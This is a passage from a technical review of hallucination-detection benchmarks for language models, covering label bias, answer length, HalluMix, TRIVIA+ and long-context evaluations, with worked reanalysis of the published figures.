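Answer length predicted the ROUGE labels better than any of the six detectors did, which is unsurprising because those labels depended heavily on length. Detectors that track length therefore scored better than they should have. Eigenscore, for example, had a correlation of 0.89 with the length of Mistral's answers. Changing the labels also changed how the detectors ranked, with semantic entropy moving from fourth under ROUGE to first under the judge.

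The paper's best-known figure is the 45.9 per cent drop for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584 in the table. That percentage divides the drop by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the drop is 31 per cent. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

This was the largest drop in AUROC for any of the six detectors, and some scores didn't fall. Averaged over the three datasets, perplexity's AUROC on Llama's answers rose from 0.715 with ROUGE to 0.725 with the judge. Giving the models five example answers also usually narrowed the gap, probably because the examples led them to answer in the short style of the references.

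Length was still a fairly good signal under the judge's labels. With examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama, length scored 0.721 and perplexity 0.784. A rule that ignores an answer's content can therefore rival some elaborate detectors, though it didn't beat the best one for either model.

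Janiak and colleagues also tested whether asking for longer answers causes more errors. Accuracy was 69.7 per cent when they asked for the briefest possible answer and 60.4 per cent when they asked for a detailed one. The body of the paper calls length a contributing cause of hallucination, but an appendix says it isn't a direct cause. The drop in accuracy doesn't show which is right, because a detailed answer makes more claims and so has more chances to be wrong.

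The judge's labels must also be validated. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and the judge agreed with them far more closely than ROUGE did. However, Janiak and colleagues chose the sample to study cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so it can't show how often either is right on ordinary answers.

### When labels and detectors share a bias

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They drew 450 questions at random from three datasets, and four people judged each answer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An LLM judge's agreement with the four people was between 0.80 and 0.85, about as high as their agreement with each other. ROUGE-L scored about 0.2 with a cut-off of 0.3 and zero with a cut-off of 0.5.

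They also worked out mathematically when bad labels matter. Let A be a detector's true AUROC, a the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

With a and b both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and a true 0.70 as 0.66. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the better detector still ranks higher. But if the labels penalise long answers, a detector that also rates them as less reliable gains an advantage and can rank above a better one. The same applies to any shared bias. For instance, unusual words could raise a detector's uncertainty and also lower an answer's overlap with the reference.

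Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods on four models and four datasets. Length looked competitive under most of the overlap measures but came last under the LLM judge. This seems to conflict with *The Illusion of Progress*, where length did fairly well under a judge. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves little room for length to vary. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length also stopped being informative when the prompt asked for detailed answers, with correct and incorrect ones averaging almost exactly the same length.

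### What carries over to RAG

Neither study tested RAG. Janiak and colleagues gave their models no retrieved text, so the models answered from memory and the detectors had no context to check the answers against. Santilli and colleagues included the passage for SQuAD but not for the other three datasets. The two studies' results therefore don't show how well HHEM, Lynx or an LLM judge compares an answer with documents. The problem with ROUGE labels doesn't affect RAGTruth, because people marked its errors by hand.

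Unsupported details also matter more in RAG than in answers to general questions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) found that even strong LLM judges can produce the same error as ROUGE. They compared judges with human labels on 900 answers to general questions. When told to look for anything the short reference didn't support, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of Mistral's 300 answers, and its agreement with the human labels was close to zero (kappa 0.02). When told to flag only contradictions and false details, its kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 0.7 with either prompt. The first instruction is wrong for general questions, where a true extra detail is harmless, but Valjakka and colleagues point out that it is often right for RAG, where the aim is faithfulness.

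Answer length also predicts hallucination in RAGTruth, on which Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty measures. For Llama 2 13B, 27 per cent of the shortest fifth of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85 per cent of the longest fifth. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.75 on that model's answers, while the best of the 46 measures scored 0.69. Humans labelled the hallucinations, so longer answers really did contain errors more often. Part of this pattern is probably due to the business descriptions, which are on average RAGTruth's longest answers and its most error-prone.

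Among answers of similar length, length was almost useless for detecting hallucinations, with an average AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57. A detector that mainly tracks length would therefore be little help in telling which of two equally long answers is wrong. Papers that test on RAGTruth should report how well length alone does and give separate results for short and long answers.

### The case for short answers

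Short answers are still popular partly because they are easy to label. A person or a model only has to decide whether an answer means the same as the reference. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) used both short and long answers. GPT-4o compared each short answer with the reference. For long answers, the researchers split the text into claims, matched each claim to the words it came from, and checked difficult cases by hand.

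The labels are also fairly unambiguous. Santilli and colleagues chose question answering because each question has one answer, and they note that even people struggle to judge objectively whether a summary is correct.

Short answers test whether a detector can compare a claim with a passage, separately from whether it can split an answer into claims or resolve pronouns. A detector that accepts "30 days" when the figure in the policy is 14 has a basic problem with that comparison.

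But a team can't calculate a detector's false-alarm rate on long answers from its rate on short ones. In the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, the Claude judge wrongly flagged about 24 per cent of HaluEval's right answers. If it made independent mistakes at that rate on each sentence, it would wrongly flag about 75 per cent of faithful five-sentence answers. Its balanced accuracy on RAGTruth's questions means that it flagged at most 35 per cent of the faithful answers there, even though they are mostly paragraphs. The judge reads an answer as a whole, and may find a bare name harder to assess than a sentence that includes its own context. For a fine-tuned detector, the calculation could instead give too low a rate for long answers, since the detector's very low false-alarm rate on HaluEval probably depends on how short the right answers are.

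## Can detectors be tested without a question?

A benchmark can leave out the question as long as each answer makes sense on its own. Emery and colleagues built HalluMix this way in 2025 and found that the ranking of seven detectors changed with the task. That finding is reliable, but the scores are much less so, because HalluMix contains no natural errors and many of its labels can be predicted from the contexts alone.

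### What the question contributes

Ravi and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if the context does not support it "when contextualized by the question". In the football item from HaluBench, the altered answer was "Rams". That word alone makes no claim, so the passage can neither support nor contradict it. It becomes a false claim only as an answer to the question of which team kicked the longest field goal. Patronus AI's recommended prompt for Lynx therefore includes the question to help the detector interpret the answer, with a note that the question does not count as background information and so isn't evidence.

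HHEM takes only the context and the answer as input, so it can do little with a one-word answer. Ragas also takes the question, but *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) warns that extracting statements from very short answers is hard and that Ragas sometimes returns no score. The researchers kept only the HaluBench answers with at least three tokens, which removed more than a third of the benchmark.

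A question can also settle an ambiguity. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) describes a summary sentence about protests and a relocation in which "in 2007" could date either one. The source supports 2007 only as the date of the protests. The summary was not written to answer a question, but if a user had asked when the protests took place, the supported reading would be the natural one.

The question can even change the label. Suppose the football answer had been "The Rams kicked a 41-yard field goal." The passage supports this answer, but the answer doesn't address the question. It is faithful under Ravi and colleagues' definition, yet they fault GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet for passing an answer that was correct but did not fit the document and question. A team has to decide whether its faithfulness detector should catch irrelevant answers or leave them to a separate check.

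Summaries and reports have no question that clarifies what a particular sentence means, only a general instruction such as "summarize this." In a conversation, the meaning of a reply may depend on several earlier turns. *HalluDetect* (2025), which looks for hallucinations in whole legal chats, describes HHEM and LettuceDetect as single-turn detectors.

Conversations also include remarks that no document could support. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of 11 datasets for testing whether a text agrees with its source, contains a reply about a skateboarding trick that begins "I remember the first one was called magic flip". *TRUE* excludes opinions and chit-chat from the facts to be checked, but all the detection approaches it tested still had trouble with personal statements.

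Some tools require a question even though they may barely need it. Promptfoo's *Context faithfulness* check is one example. In Promptfoo's sample case, the context says that Paris is the capital of France, and the answer adds that the city has 2.2 million residents. A reader can tell that the population figure is unsupported without knowing the question.

### How Quotient AI built HalluMix

Quotient AI says it made HalluMix to test its own detectors because existing benchmarks did not reflect what it saw in production. HalluMix has 6,500 items, half faithful and half hallucinated, from 18 existing datasets. Each item has a list of text chunks, an answer, a label and the name of the source dataset. Quotient AI's *Introducing HalluMix* (2025) lists the sources.

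| Type | Sources | Faithful items | Hallucinated items | Mean answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | SNLI, SNLI-hard, All-NLI, MNLI, RTE, WNLI | The second text follows from the first | The second text contradicts the first or does not follow from it | 11 |
| Question answering | SQuAD v2, DROP, Dolly, PubMedQA, NarrativeQA | The dataset's own answer | A different answer from the same passage, an answer that belongs to another text, or a wrong answer written by a language model | 32 |
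| Summaries | CNN/Daily Mail, XSum, DialogSum, arXiv, PubMed, GovReport, AltLex | A human summary with its own document | A human summary with an unrelated document | 174 |

The inference datasets are well suited to testing detectors without a question. They consist of pairs of texts, labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The last two labels correspond to contradicted and unsupported content in RAG.

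Emery and colleagues had a language model turn one-word answers into sentences. For the question "What color is the car?", the answer "Red" became "The car is red." One hallucinated item from DROP reads "The first field goal was by the Ravens", but in the passage Denver's kicker made it. A detector can find that error without seeing the question.

They then cut each context into chunks of whole sentences and shuffled the chunks, because retrieval systems often return text out of order. They added ten chunks from unrelated documents to the faithful items to imitate irrelevant search results. They added none to the hallucinated items, in case a chunk happened to support the false claim.

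### Seven detectors, three rankings

Emery and colleagues chose detectors practical to run, with models of around 8 billion parameters. Lynx and Ragas require a question, and Microsoft's Azure Groundedness accepts one. The researchers entered "None" for items without a question. They also joined the chunks for Lynx and HHEM, which need a single text.

The overall accuracies below are theirs. The other three columns are plain averages of the accuracies they report for each source.

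| Detector | Uses a question? | Overall | Inference | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | No | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B | No | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Lynx 8B | Required | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Ragas | Required | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Azure Groundedness | Optional | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| HHEM 2.1 | No | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
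| Google Vertex AI Grounding | No | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

(Azure's scores may be too high, because it could not process 304 of the longest items.)

The detectors' overall scores are fairly close, but their ranking changes greatly between tasks. On summaries of PubMed articles, Lynx was 91 per cent accurate and Bespoke-MiniCheck 58 per cent. On RTE, a set of short inference items, Bespoke-MiniCheck scored 97 per cent and Lynx 75 per cent. Quotient's detector is first overall but sixth on summaries. Without the summaries, Lynx drops from third overall to fifth.

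Lynx did better than any other detector on the summaries, which had no questions. The missing question therefore may not explain its poor inference score, even though Ravi and colleagues trained it on questions and answers. Running Lynx on the question-answering items with and without their questions would measure the effect of a missing question directly.

Length doesn't explain Lynx's results either. Quotient AI's announcement says Lynx did well on summaries but struggled with the shorter inference and question-answering tasks. In the published scores, however, Lynx was the best of the seven on question answering, where answers average only 32 tokens, and its weakness was inference. HHEM fits the length explanation better, as it did clearly worse on both shorter tasks than on summaries.

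### Why did sentence checkers reject good summaries?

Quotient's detector and Bespoke-MiniCheck both check an answer one sentence at a time and reject the whole answer if any sentence fails. Bespoke Labs, which makes Bespoke-MiniCheck, describes this approach as simple and effective in practice. On HalluMix's summaries, both detectors caught nearly all the hallucinated items, so almost all of their mistakes were false alarms. Bespoke-MiniCheck was 58 per cent accurate on PubMed, which means it rejected about 84 per cent of the faithful summaries, since about half the items are faithful. On government reports, it was 51 per cent accurate and so rejected about 98 per cent of the faithful summaries.

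Emery and colleagues think the cause is lost connections between sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to something in an earlier sentence. They suggest showing the detector the neighbouring sentences, or checking the whole paragraph again after the first pass. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of existing detectors and propose ContextCheck, a detector that resolves such ambiguities before checking each sentence.

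But false alarms add up over a long answer. A detector that wrongly flags 17 per cent of supported sentences would reject about 84 per cent of faithful ten-sentence summaries, if its errors were independent. Bespoke-MiniCheck's accuracy on the inference items, most of which are a single short sentence, is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 19 per cent. In *MiniCheck*'s rewriting experiment, making claims stand alone did not help GPT-4, which also counts against the authors' explanation.

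There is better evidence that splitting up the context does harm. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) tested trained fact-checkers on RAGTruth and found that one given the whole context did better than versions given one chunk at a time. This supports part of the authors' account, since Lynx and HHEM read HalluMix's contexts as one text. However, all of Bouke's fact-checkers judged each sentence of the answer separately, so the experiment can't show whether splitting the answer matters too.

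### HalluMix by its own standard

Emery and colleagues criticised other benchmarks for using synthetic errors, but none of the errors in HalluMix comes from a model instructed to answer correctly. People deliberately wrote false statements for the inference items. The summaries labelled as hallucinated are good summaries attached to the wrong documents, and the wrong answers are swapped or invented.

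Using mismatched summaries avoids the main flaw of HaluEval. The faithful and hallucinated summaries come from the same human writers, so neither length nor style should reveal the label. Among the inference items, SNLI-hard leaves out pairs that a classifier can label from the second text alone. The seven detectors averaged 0.81 on it and 0.82 on ordinary SNLI, so they evidently gained little from such clues.

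A mismatched summary is far too easy to catch. If the summary is about heart disease and the document is about black holes, a detector can flag the error from the difference in topic alone. Natural errors are usually small mistakes in a text on the right topic. HalluMix's DROP items are closer to natural errors because the false answer is another value from the same passage. Excluding Lynx, which was trained on DROP, the detectors averaged 0.68 on DROP and 0.82 on NarrativeQA, where the false answers belong to other stories. Some of that gap may be due to the counting and comparing that DROP requires.

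Lynx's accuracy of 94 per cent on government reports therefore doesn't show that it could find one wrong figure in a report. Liu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Lynx on SummEval, a set of summaries written by 16 models and containing natural errors. Lynx had a macro F1 of 68 on SummEval, compared with 88 on PubMedQA, and an accuracy of 78 per cent. In the version of SummEval that *TRUE* uses, 82 per cent of the summaries are faithful, so a detector that never flagged anything would be more accurate than that. Patronus AI reports that the version of Lynx in HalluMix scored only 61 per cent on QuALITY, a set with long contexts, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 62.

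#### The irrelevant chunks

Only faithful items received irrelevant chunks, so a context that mixes topics is a strong clue that the answer is faithful. A reader could guess the labels of the paper's two printed examples without looking at the answers. The hallucinated example has a single passage about a football game. The faithful one is about the video game series Final Fantasy, but its chunks also mention a pet pig, a Slayer album, ancient Egypt and a boy with two pumpkins in a wagon.

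Detectors that have never seen HalluMix's labels can't have learned this clue, so it probably didn't inflate the published scores. But it would be a serious problem for anyone who trained a detector on one part of HalluMix and tested it on another, because the detector might do quite well just by counting the chunks.

The extra chunks may have lowered the published scores instead. They make the evidence for a faithful answer harder to find, but don't create this difficulty for hallucinated items. This would increase false alarms without affecting recall. The published precision and recall imply that the detectors wrongly flagged between 22 per cent (Azure) and 45 per cent (Vertex) of faithful items, but they don't show how many of these errors are due to the added text. Adding irrelevant chunks to both kinds of item, and checking that they don't support the false claims, would remove the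 clue and the imbalance.

#### Human summaries that are not faithful

HalluMix labels a human summary as faithful whenever it appears with its own document. This assumption is wrong for XSum, where the "summary" of each BBC article is the journalist's introductory sentence. That sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three people check the summaries that journalists had written for 500 XSum articles. In 76.9 per cent of the summaries, all three marked at least one of the same words as hallucinated. For the best of the four summarization models tested, the figure was slightly lower, at 73.1 per cent. Most of the journalists' additions were probably true. For example, one summary gave the year of a London mayoral election as 2016. The article did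 not mention the year, so it still counts as unsupported under the definition of faithfulness used for RAG.

If anything, 76.9 per cent is a low estimate, because all three annotators had to agree that a summary was unfaithful. By this rule, about 23 per cent of the human and model summaries combined were faithful. *TRUE* applied a majority vote to the same 2,500 summaries, and only 10.2 per cent counted as faithful.

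A detector that agreed perfectly with Maynez and colleagues' annotators would do poorly on HalluMix's XSum items. It would correctly flag all the mismatched summaries, but would pass only 23.1 per cent of the ones labelled faithful:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.231 ≈ 0.62

Four of the seven detectors scored above this, with Azure highest at 0.80. To do so, they must have passed summaries that the annotators would have marked as hallucinated. The three detectors that scored between 0.60 and 0.62 may look weak here partly because they are strict.

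XSum is an unusual dataset, and the other six sources of summaries may be much cleaner. But *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers who doubted the summaries in several datasets had people check whether they were faithful to the source documents. HalluMix did not include this check, so some of the "false alarms" on long summaries could be correct.

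#### Training data and the winner

Lynx, which was trained on material from DROP and PubMedQA, came first on both, scoring 93 per cent on PubMedQA, where no other detector exceeded 67. Emery and colleagues suspected that some detectors had seen some of the sources in training, but gave SNLI and SQuAD as examples. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, from the company Cleanlab, leaves out Lynx's scores on datasets it was trained on. If HalluMix did the same for DROP and PubMedQA, Quotient's detector would rank first on the remaining question-answering sources, averaging 0.90 to Lynx's 0.88.

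Lynx's training therefore does not explain Quotient's overall lead, but that lead is still weak evidence that Quotient sells the best detector. The company designed the test and decided how much each task counts. Its detector leads by 1.3 percentage points, and the sampling error on each score is about half a point. Giving summaries more weight would put Lynx ahead.

Emery and colleagues also conclude that trained detectors do not generally beat well-prompted general-purpose models. Their results only partly support this, because the trained detectors Bespoke-MiniCheck and Lynx both ranked above Ragas, the other prompt-based method. The weaker claim that a prompted judge can compete with trained detectors fits these results and those of Chen and colleagues on natural errors.

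### Task differences with natural errors

Tests on model-written responses support HalluMix's finding that detector rankings change with the task. Li and colleagues had models answer questions and summarize XSum articles, then ran the same detectors on both. On Llama 3.2 3B's responses, the three families of detectors had average AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69 for question answering and 0.56 to 0.61 for summaries. One version of SelfCheckGPT came first on summaries but eighth on question answering. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, however, a detector called PRISM came first on both tasks. GPT-4o mini labelled the responses using reference answers, so the faults in XSum's human summaries may have affected some labels.

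*Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a benchmark in four languages, found a similar gap. Recent frontier models detected hallucinations well in question answering but did substantially worse on dialogue summaries. A team whose system writes summaries could easily overestimate a detector if it saw only question-answering scores.

For some detectors, question answering is the harder case. Bouke tested a method that uses a language model to calculate how probable each sentence of an answer is with the context and without it. For a sentence of n tokens, the score is

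gap = (1/n) × Σ [log p(token | context) − log p(token | no context)]

where each probability also takes account of the preceding tokens. A sentence that relies on the context should become much less probable without it, so a small gap is a warning sign. The method needs no training, and its AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.72 and 0.75, depending on the language model. It was weakest on short-answer questions. If the model already knows the answer, removing the context hardly changes the probability, and a well-supported answer looks unsupported. A benchmark with only short factual questions would make this method seem worse than it is for summaries.

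Detectors could be tested without questions, and on natural errors, before HalluMix. *TRUE* pairs each text with a source and a human label, and needs no question. About 6,700 of its items are summaries and dialogue replies that models wrote, more than HalluMix contains in total. FaithBench's summaries don't need a question either. But the models in *TRUE* date from 2022 or earlier, and their mistakes may not resemble those of current models. A useful successor would collect summaries, reports and replies from current models, have people label them, and publish a separate score for each task.

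## What changes when the context is long or has many documents?

A long context can exceed a detector's input limit, and even one that fits contains more text that can mislead the detector. In published tests, performance usually drops most for small and specially trained detectors, while some recent general-purpose models do well even on texts as long as a novel. But most benchmarks with very long contexts use planted errors, so there is much less evidence about errors that models make naturally.

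### Why one short passage is an easy case

HaluEval puts the facts for each question together in one short passage, so a detector doesn't have to search for the evidence or decide which of several texts to rely on.

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test built from the logs of working RAG systems, reports that these systems return 10 to 20 documents with a lot of irrelevant content. Sometimes the documents are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. In these cases, the best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, correctly declined to answer only 42.7 per cent of the time. A benchmark whose passages always contain the answer misses this source of hallucinations.

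Irrelevant text can mislead a model even when the model also has the right passage. In *The Distracting Effect* (2025), adding a highly distracting passage lowered models' accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. Distracting text can also mislead judges. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a plausible but wrong document raised a judge's false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

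### How detectors fail on longer contexts

Some detectors can process only part of a long context. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer saying that a contract allows termination with 30 days' notice. Contracts are often 15,000 to 30,000 tokens long, but most small detectors can process only about 8,000. If the termination clause comes past that limit, the detector can't check the answer against it.

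Other detectors reject long inputs, which makes their scores hard to interpret. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two responses to a long text. Microsoft Decision-1 was right on about 46 per cent of all items but 70 per cent of those it answered, because most of the longest items exceeded its input limit. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem with LLM judges.

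Evidence may also be split across documents. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One text mentions one purchase, another mentions the second, and a third explains the strategy. The three texts support the claim only when combined. MiniCheck, which needs a single document to support each sentence, would reject the claim.

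A detector can also make the opposite mistake and find support in the wrong place. *Osiris* (2025) gives an example in which the right answer is the San Francisco Symphony, which collaborated with Metallica. The altered answer is the Berlin Philharmonic, which the context also mentions but which did not work with the band. A detector that only checks whether the name appears in the context would accept the altered answer.

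A detector becomes more likely to accept an unsupported claim as the context grows. Suppose it splits the context into pieces and accepts a claim if any piece seems to support it. If it wrongly finds support in 1 per cent of pieces and its mistakes are independent, it will accept an unsupported claim 5 per cent of the time with five pieces, 18 per cent with 20 and 63 per cent with 100. False alarms accumulate in the same way on long answers.

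### How TRIVIA+ was built

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ partly because existing RAG benchmarks had short contexts. They compared the lengths in characters:

| Benchmark | Median context | Mean context | Longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 321 | 344 | 1,557 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 1,200 | 1,300 | 2,800 |
| Dolly | 2,970 | 3,100 | 5,990 |
| TRIVIA+ | 2,800 | 9,300 | 94,000 |

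TRIVIA+ has by far the highest mean context length, but its median is slightly below Dolly's. A minority of very long contexts raises the mean. About 70 per cent of its items have contexts of 5,000 characters or less.

The questions and contexts come from five existing datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO, COVID-QA and DROP. Chen and colleagues gave them to a large commercial model, which they say they cannot name for legal reasons. They kept the questions where the model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference answer, because they expected such answers to contain more hallucinations. They then gave the same questions and contexts to two open models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

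The result is 3,224 answers, of which 35 per cent contain a hallucination. People labelled every sentence, and an answer counted as hallucinated if any of its sentences did. In one example, the context gives the dates of the Battle of Gettysburg and says that it had the most casualties of the war, but doesn't give a number. The answer adds that there were over 50,000, so the whole answer counts as hallucinated.

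### Do detectors get worse as contexts grow?

Chen and colleagues split their results by context length and concluded that all detectors get much worse beyond 5,000 characters. The table shows their F1 scores. The last row shows the F1 for flagging every answer, calculated from the prevalence of hallucinations in each group.

| | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
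| Claude judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Claude judge, three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Claude judge, rewritten prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| Prevalence | 40.0% | 36.6% | 27.8% |
| Flagging every answer | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

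The share of hallucinated answers falls as contexts get longer, which by itself lowers F1. Across all of TRIVIA+, the plain Claude judge caught 82 per cent of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged about 29 per cent of faithful ones, a figure calculated from the published precision and accuracy. If those rates were the same at every length, F1 would be 0.73 in the short group and 0.64 in the long one. That drop of 0.09 matches the actual drop, so there is no sign that the judge itself got worse.

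The same calculation for the fine-tuned Mistral predicts a drop of 0.09, but its F1 fell by 0.22, so prevalence explains less than half of the decline. Its training may explain some of the rest, because Chen and colleagues left out the longest 16 per cent of the training examples. The F1 of SelfCheckGPT with Claude also fell by much more than prevalence predicts.

These estimates are rough. The prevalence figures cover all 3,224 answers, but the detectors were scored on a test set of 645, which would include only about 200 with long contexts. The length groups probably also contain different mixes of questions. Half of the answers to DROP's questions are hallucinated, compared with 14 per cent for COVID-QA, so some of the apparent effect of length may come from differences between the source datasets.

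ReDeEP ran out of memory on some long texts. It uses a language model's attention, which records how strongly the model connects each token to the others, and the memory needed to store this grows with the square of the text's length. Depending on the model, 14 to 22 per cent of TRIVIA+'s test answers needed more memory than a 95-gigabyte graphics card has.

Chen and colleagues gave the unprocessed answers a neutral score. ReDeEP's AUROC was about 0.60 on TRIVIA+, compared with about 0.73 on RAGTruth. If every comparison involving an unprocessed answer was decided by chance, the AUROC on the remaining answers would be 0.63 to 0.66, still below the RAGTruth result, so memory limits don't explain the whole difference.

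### What TRIVIA+ leaves out

TRIVIA+ contains only question answering, so it doesn't test how detectors handle summaries of long documents. Most of its hallucinated answers also come from older models, with Gemma and Mixtral producing about 84 per cent by the published rates. An unnamed model produced the rest, so other researchers can't check whether its errors resemble those of the model they use.

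The ROUGE filter affects which errors appear. In the earlier *Grey's Anatomy* example, "23 episodes" overlaps heavily with the correct "24 episodes", so the filter would remove a question that the commercial model answered this way. Long answers pass more easily. If the reference is one word, even a correct answer that includes it will score below 0.1 once it reaches 20 words.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may exclude subtle errors. They reply that detectors did about equally well on answers with a ROUGE score below 0.01 and on those between 0.01 and 0.1. But both groups have very low overlap, so comparing them reveals little about the answers the filter removed. Two of the three detectors they compared also did slightly better on the group with less overlap, as critics of the filter would expect.

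### Planted errors in long documents

To test a detector that can read 32,000 tokens, Liu, He and colleagues collected stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A language model wrote responses to them, and the researchers planted errors in half of the responses and labelled the errors automatically. The test set has 337 samples averaging about 17,500 tokens.

Their detector had a recall of 0.55, compared with 0.06 for a version limited to 8,000 tokens, which truncated 95 per cent of the samples. They attribute the lower recall to truncation removing the evidence. This is puzzling, because a detector without the evidence should flag too many claims as unsupported, including the planted errors, and so have high recall.

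Truncation may instead have removed the answers themselves. The detector's input puts the document first and the answer last, and the paper doesn't say which part was cut in the shorter version. About 5 per cent of the samples fitted without truncation, which is close to the 6 per cent recall. The result therefore doesn't establish that the shorter version failed because evidence was missing.

The longer version scored a word-level F1 of 0.53 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.62 for LettuceDetect. In a separate test, the underlying model reliably used information up to about 2,000 tokens away but struggled beyond 4,000. A detector that accepts 32,000 tokens may therefore miss connections between distant parts of a document. The longer version's main advantage over an LLM judge is speed, since it can check 24,000 tokens in 63 milliseconds.

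*LongNovel* is a better test of how length affects detection because half the summaries are hallucinated at every length, so prevalence can't distort the comparison. The table gives balanced accuracy for some detectors, with lengths in tokens.

| | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
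| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |

Most models did worse on the longest texts than on the shortest, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did not. Each of the two longest lengths has only 100 summaries, so small differences in scores are unreliable. For GPT-5.2-chat at 100,000 tokens, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 0.82, which includes its score at 16,000 tokens.

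Some models stopped doing the task. At 64,000 tokens and above, Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one it was given. These responses counted as wrong, and the model's balanced accuracy was zero.

Detection rates also varied by type of error. GPT-5.2-chat identified 83 per cent of the wrong numbers but only 36 per cent of the cases where a summary put events in the wrong order. A detector can often check a number against one sentence, but to check the order of events, it may have to compare passages many chapters apart.

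Splitting the work into smaller checks did not reliably help. The researchers divided each summary into short pieces and compared each one with the most relevant part of the novel. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2-chat's balanced accuracy from 0.81 to 0.83 but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 0.68 to 0.51. The researchers think the weaker model's mistakes added up over the many checks, as they do when a detector judges a long answer sentence by sentence.

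The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did well on texts of 100,000 tokens, although it was trained on texts of only about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. But its training data included errors planted in the same way as those in the test, so part of the gain may not carry over to natural errors. Of the 600 test summaries, 156 have planted errors, 232 are models' own summaries that other models labelled, and 212 are based on human summaries.

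### Length or natural errors?

Labeling natural errors is especially laborious in long texts. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) avoided most of that work by planting errors in about half of its summaries of book chapters.

Metropolitansky and Larson show that a benchmark can combine long source material with errors that models make naturally. They had models summarize 22 books and answer 20 questions about a collection of 1,479 news articles, then split the summaries and answers into claims for people to label. However, to save work, they reused earlier labels for 48 per cent of the claims about the books. For the news, they gave annotators the nine or ten articles linked to each claim, but someone had to consult other articles for 13 per cent of the claims.

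| Data | Mean source length, tokens | Errors | Main source of labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIVIA+ | About 2,300 | Natural | People | 3,224 answers |
| *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* | 5,101 | Planted | Automatic | 7,457 summaries |
| *Fast and Faithful* | 17,500 | Planted | Automatic | 337 answers |
| *LongNovel*, test set | 16,000 to 100,000 | Both | Models and planting | 600 summaries |
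| *VeriTrail*, books | 118,000 | Natural | People | 734 claims |
| *VeriTrail*, news | 1.19 million in total | Natural | People | 560 claims |

(The figure for TRIVIA+ assumes four characters per token.)

Combining long contexts with natural errors leaves only a small sample of errors. Going by the published percentages, only 96 of the scored claims about books and 127 of those about news were unsupported. The news answers came from GraphRAG, which has a model write intermediate summaries before the final answer, so their errors may differ from those of an ordinary RAG system.

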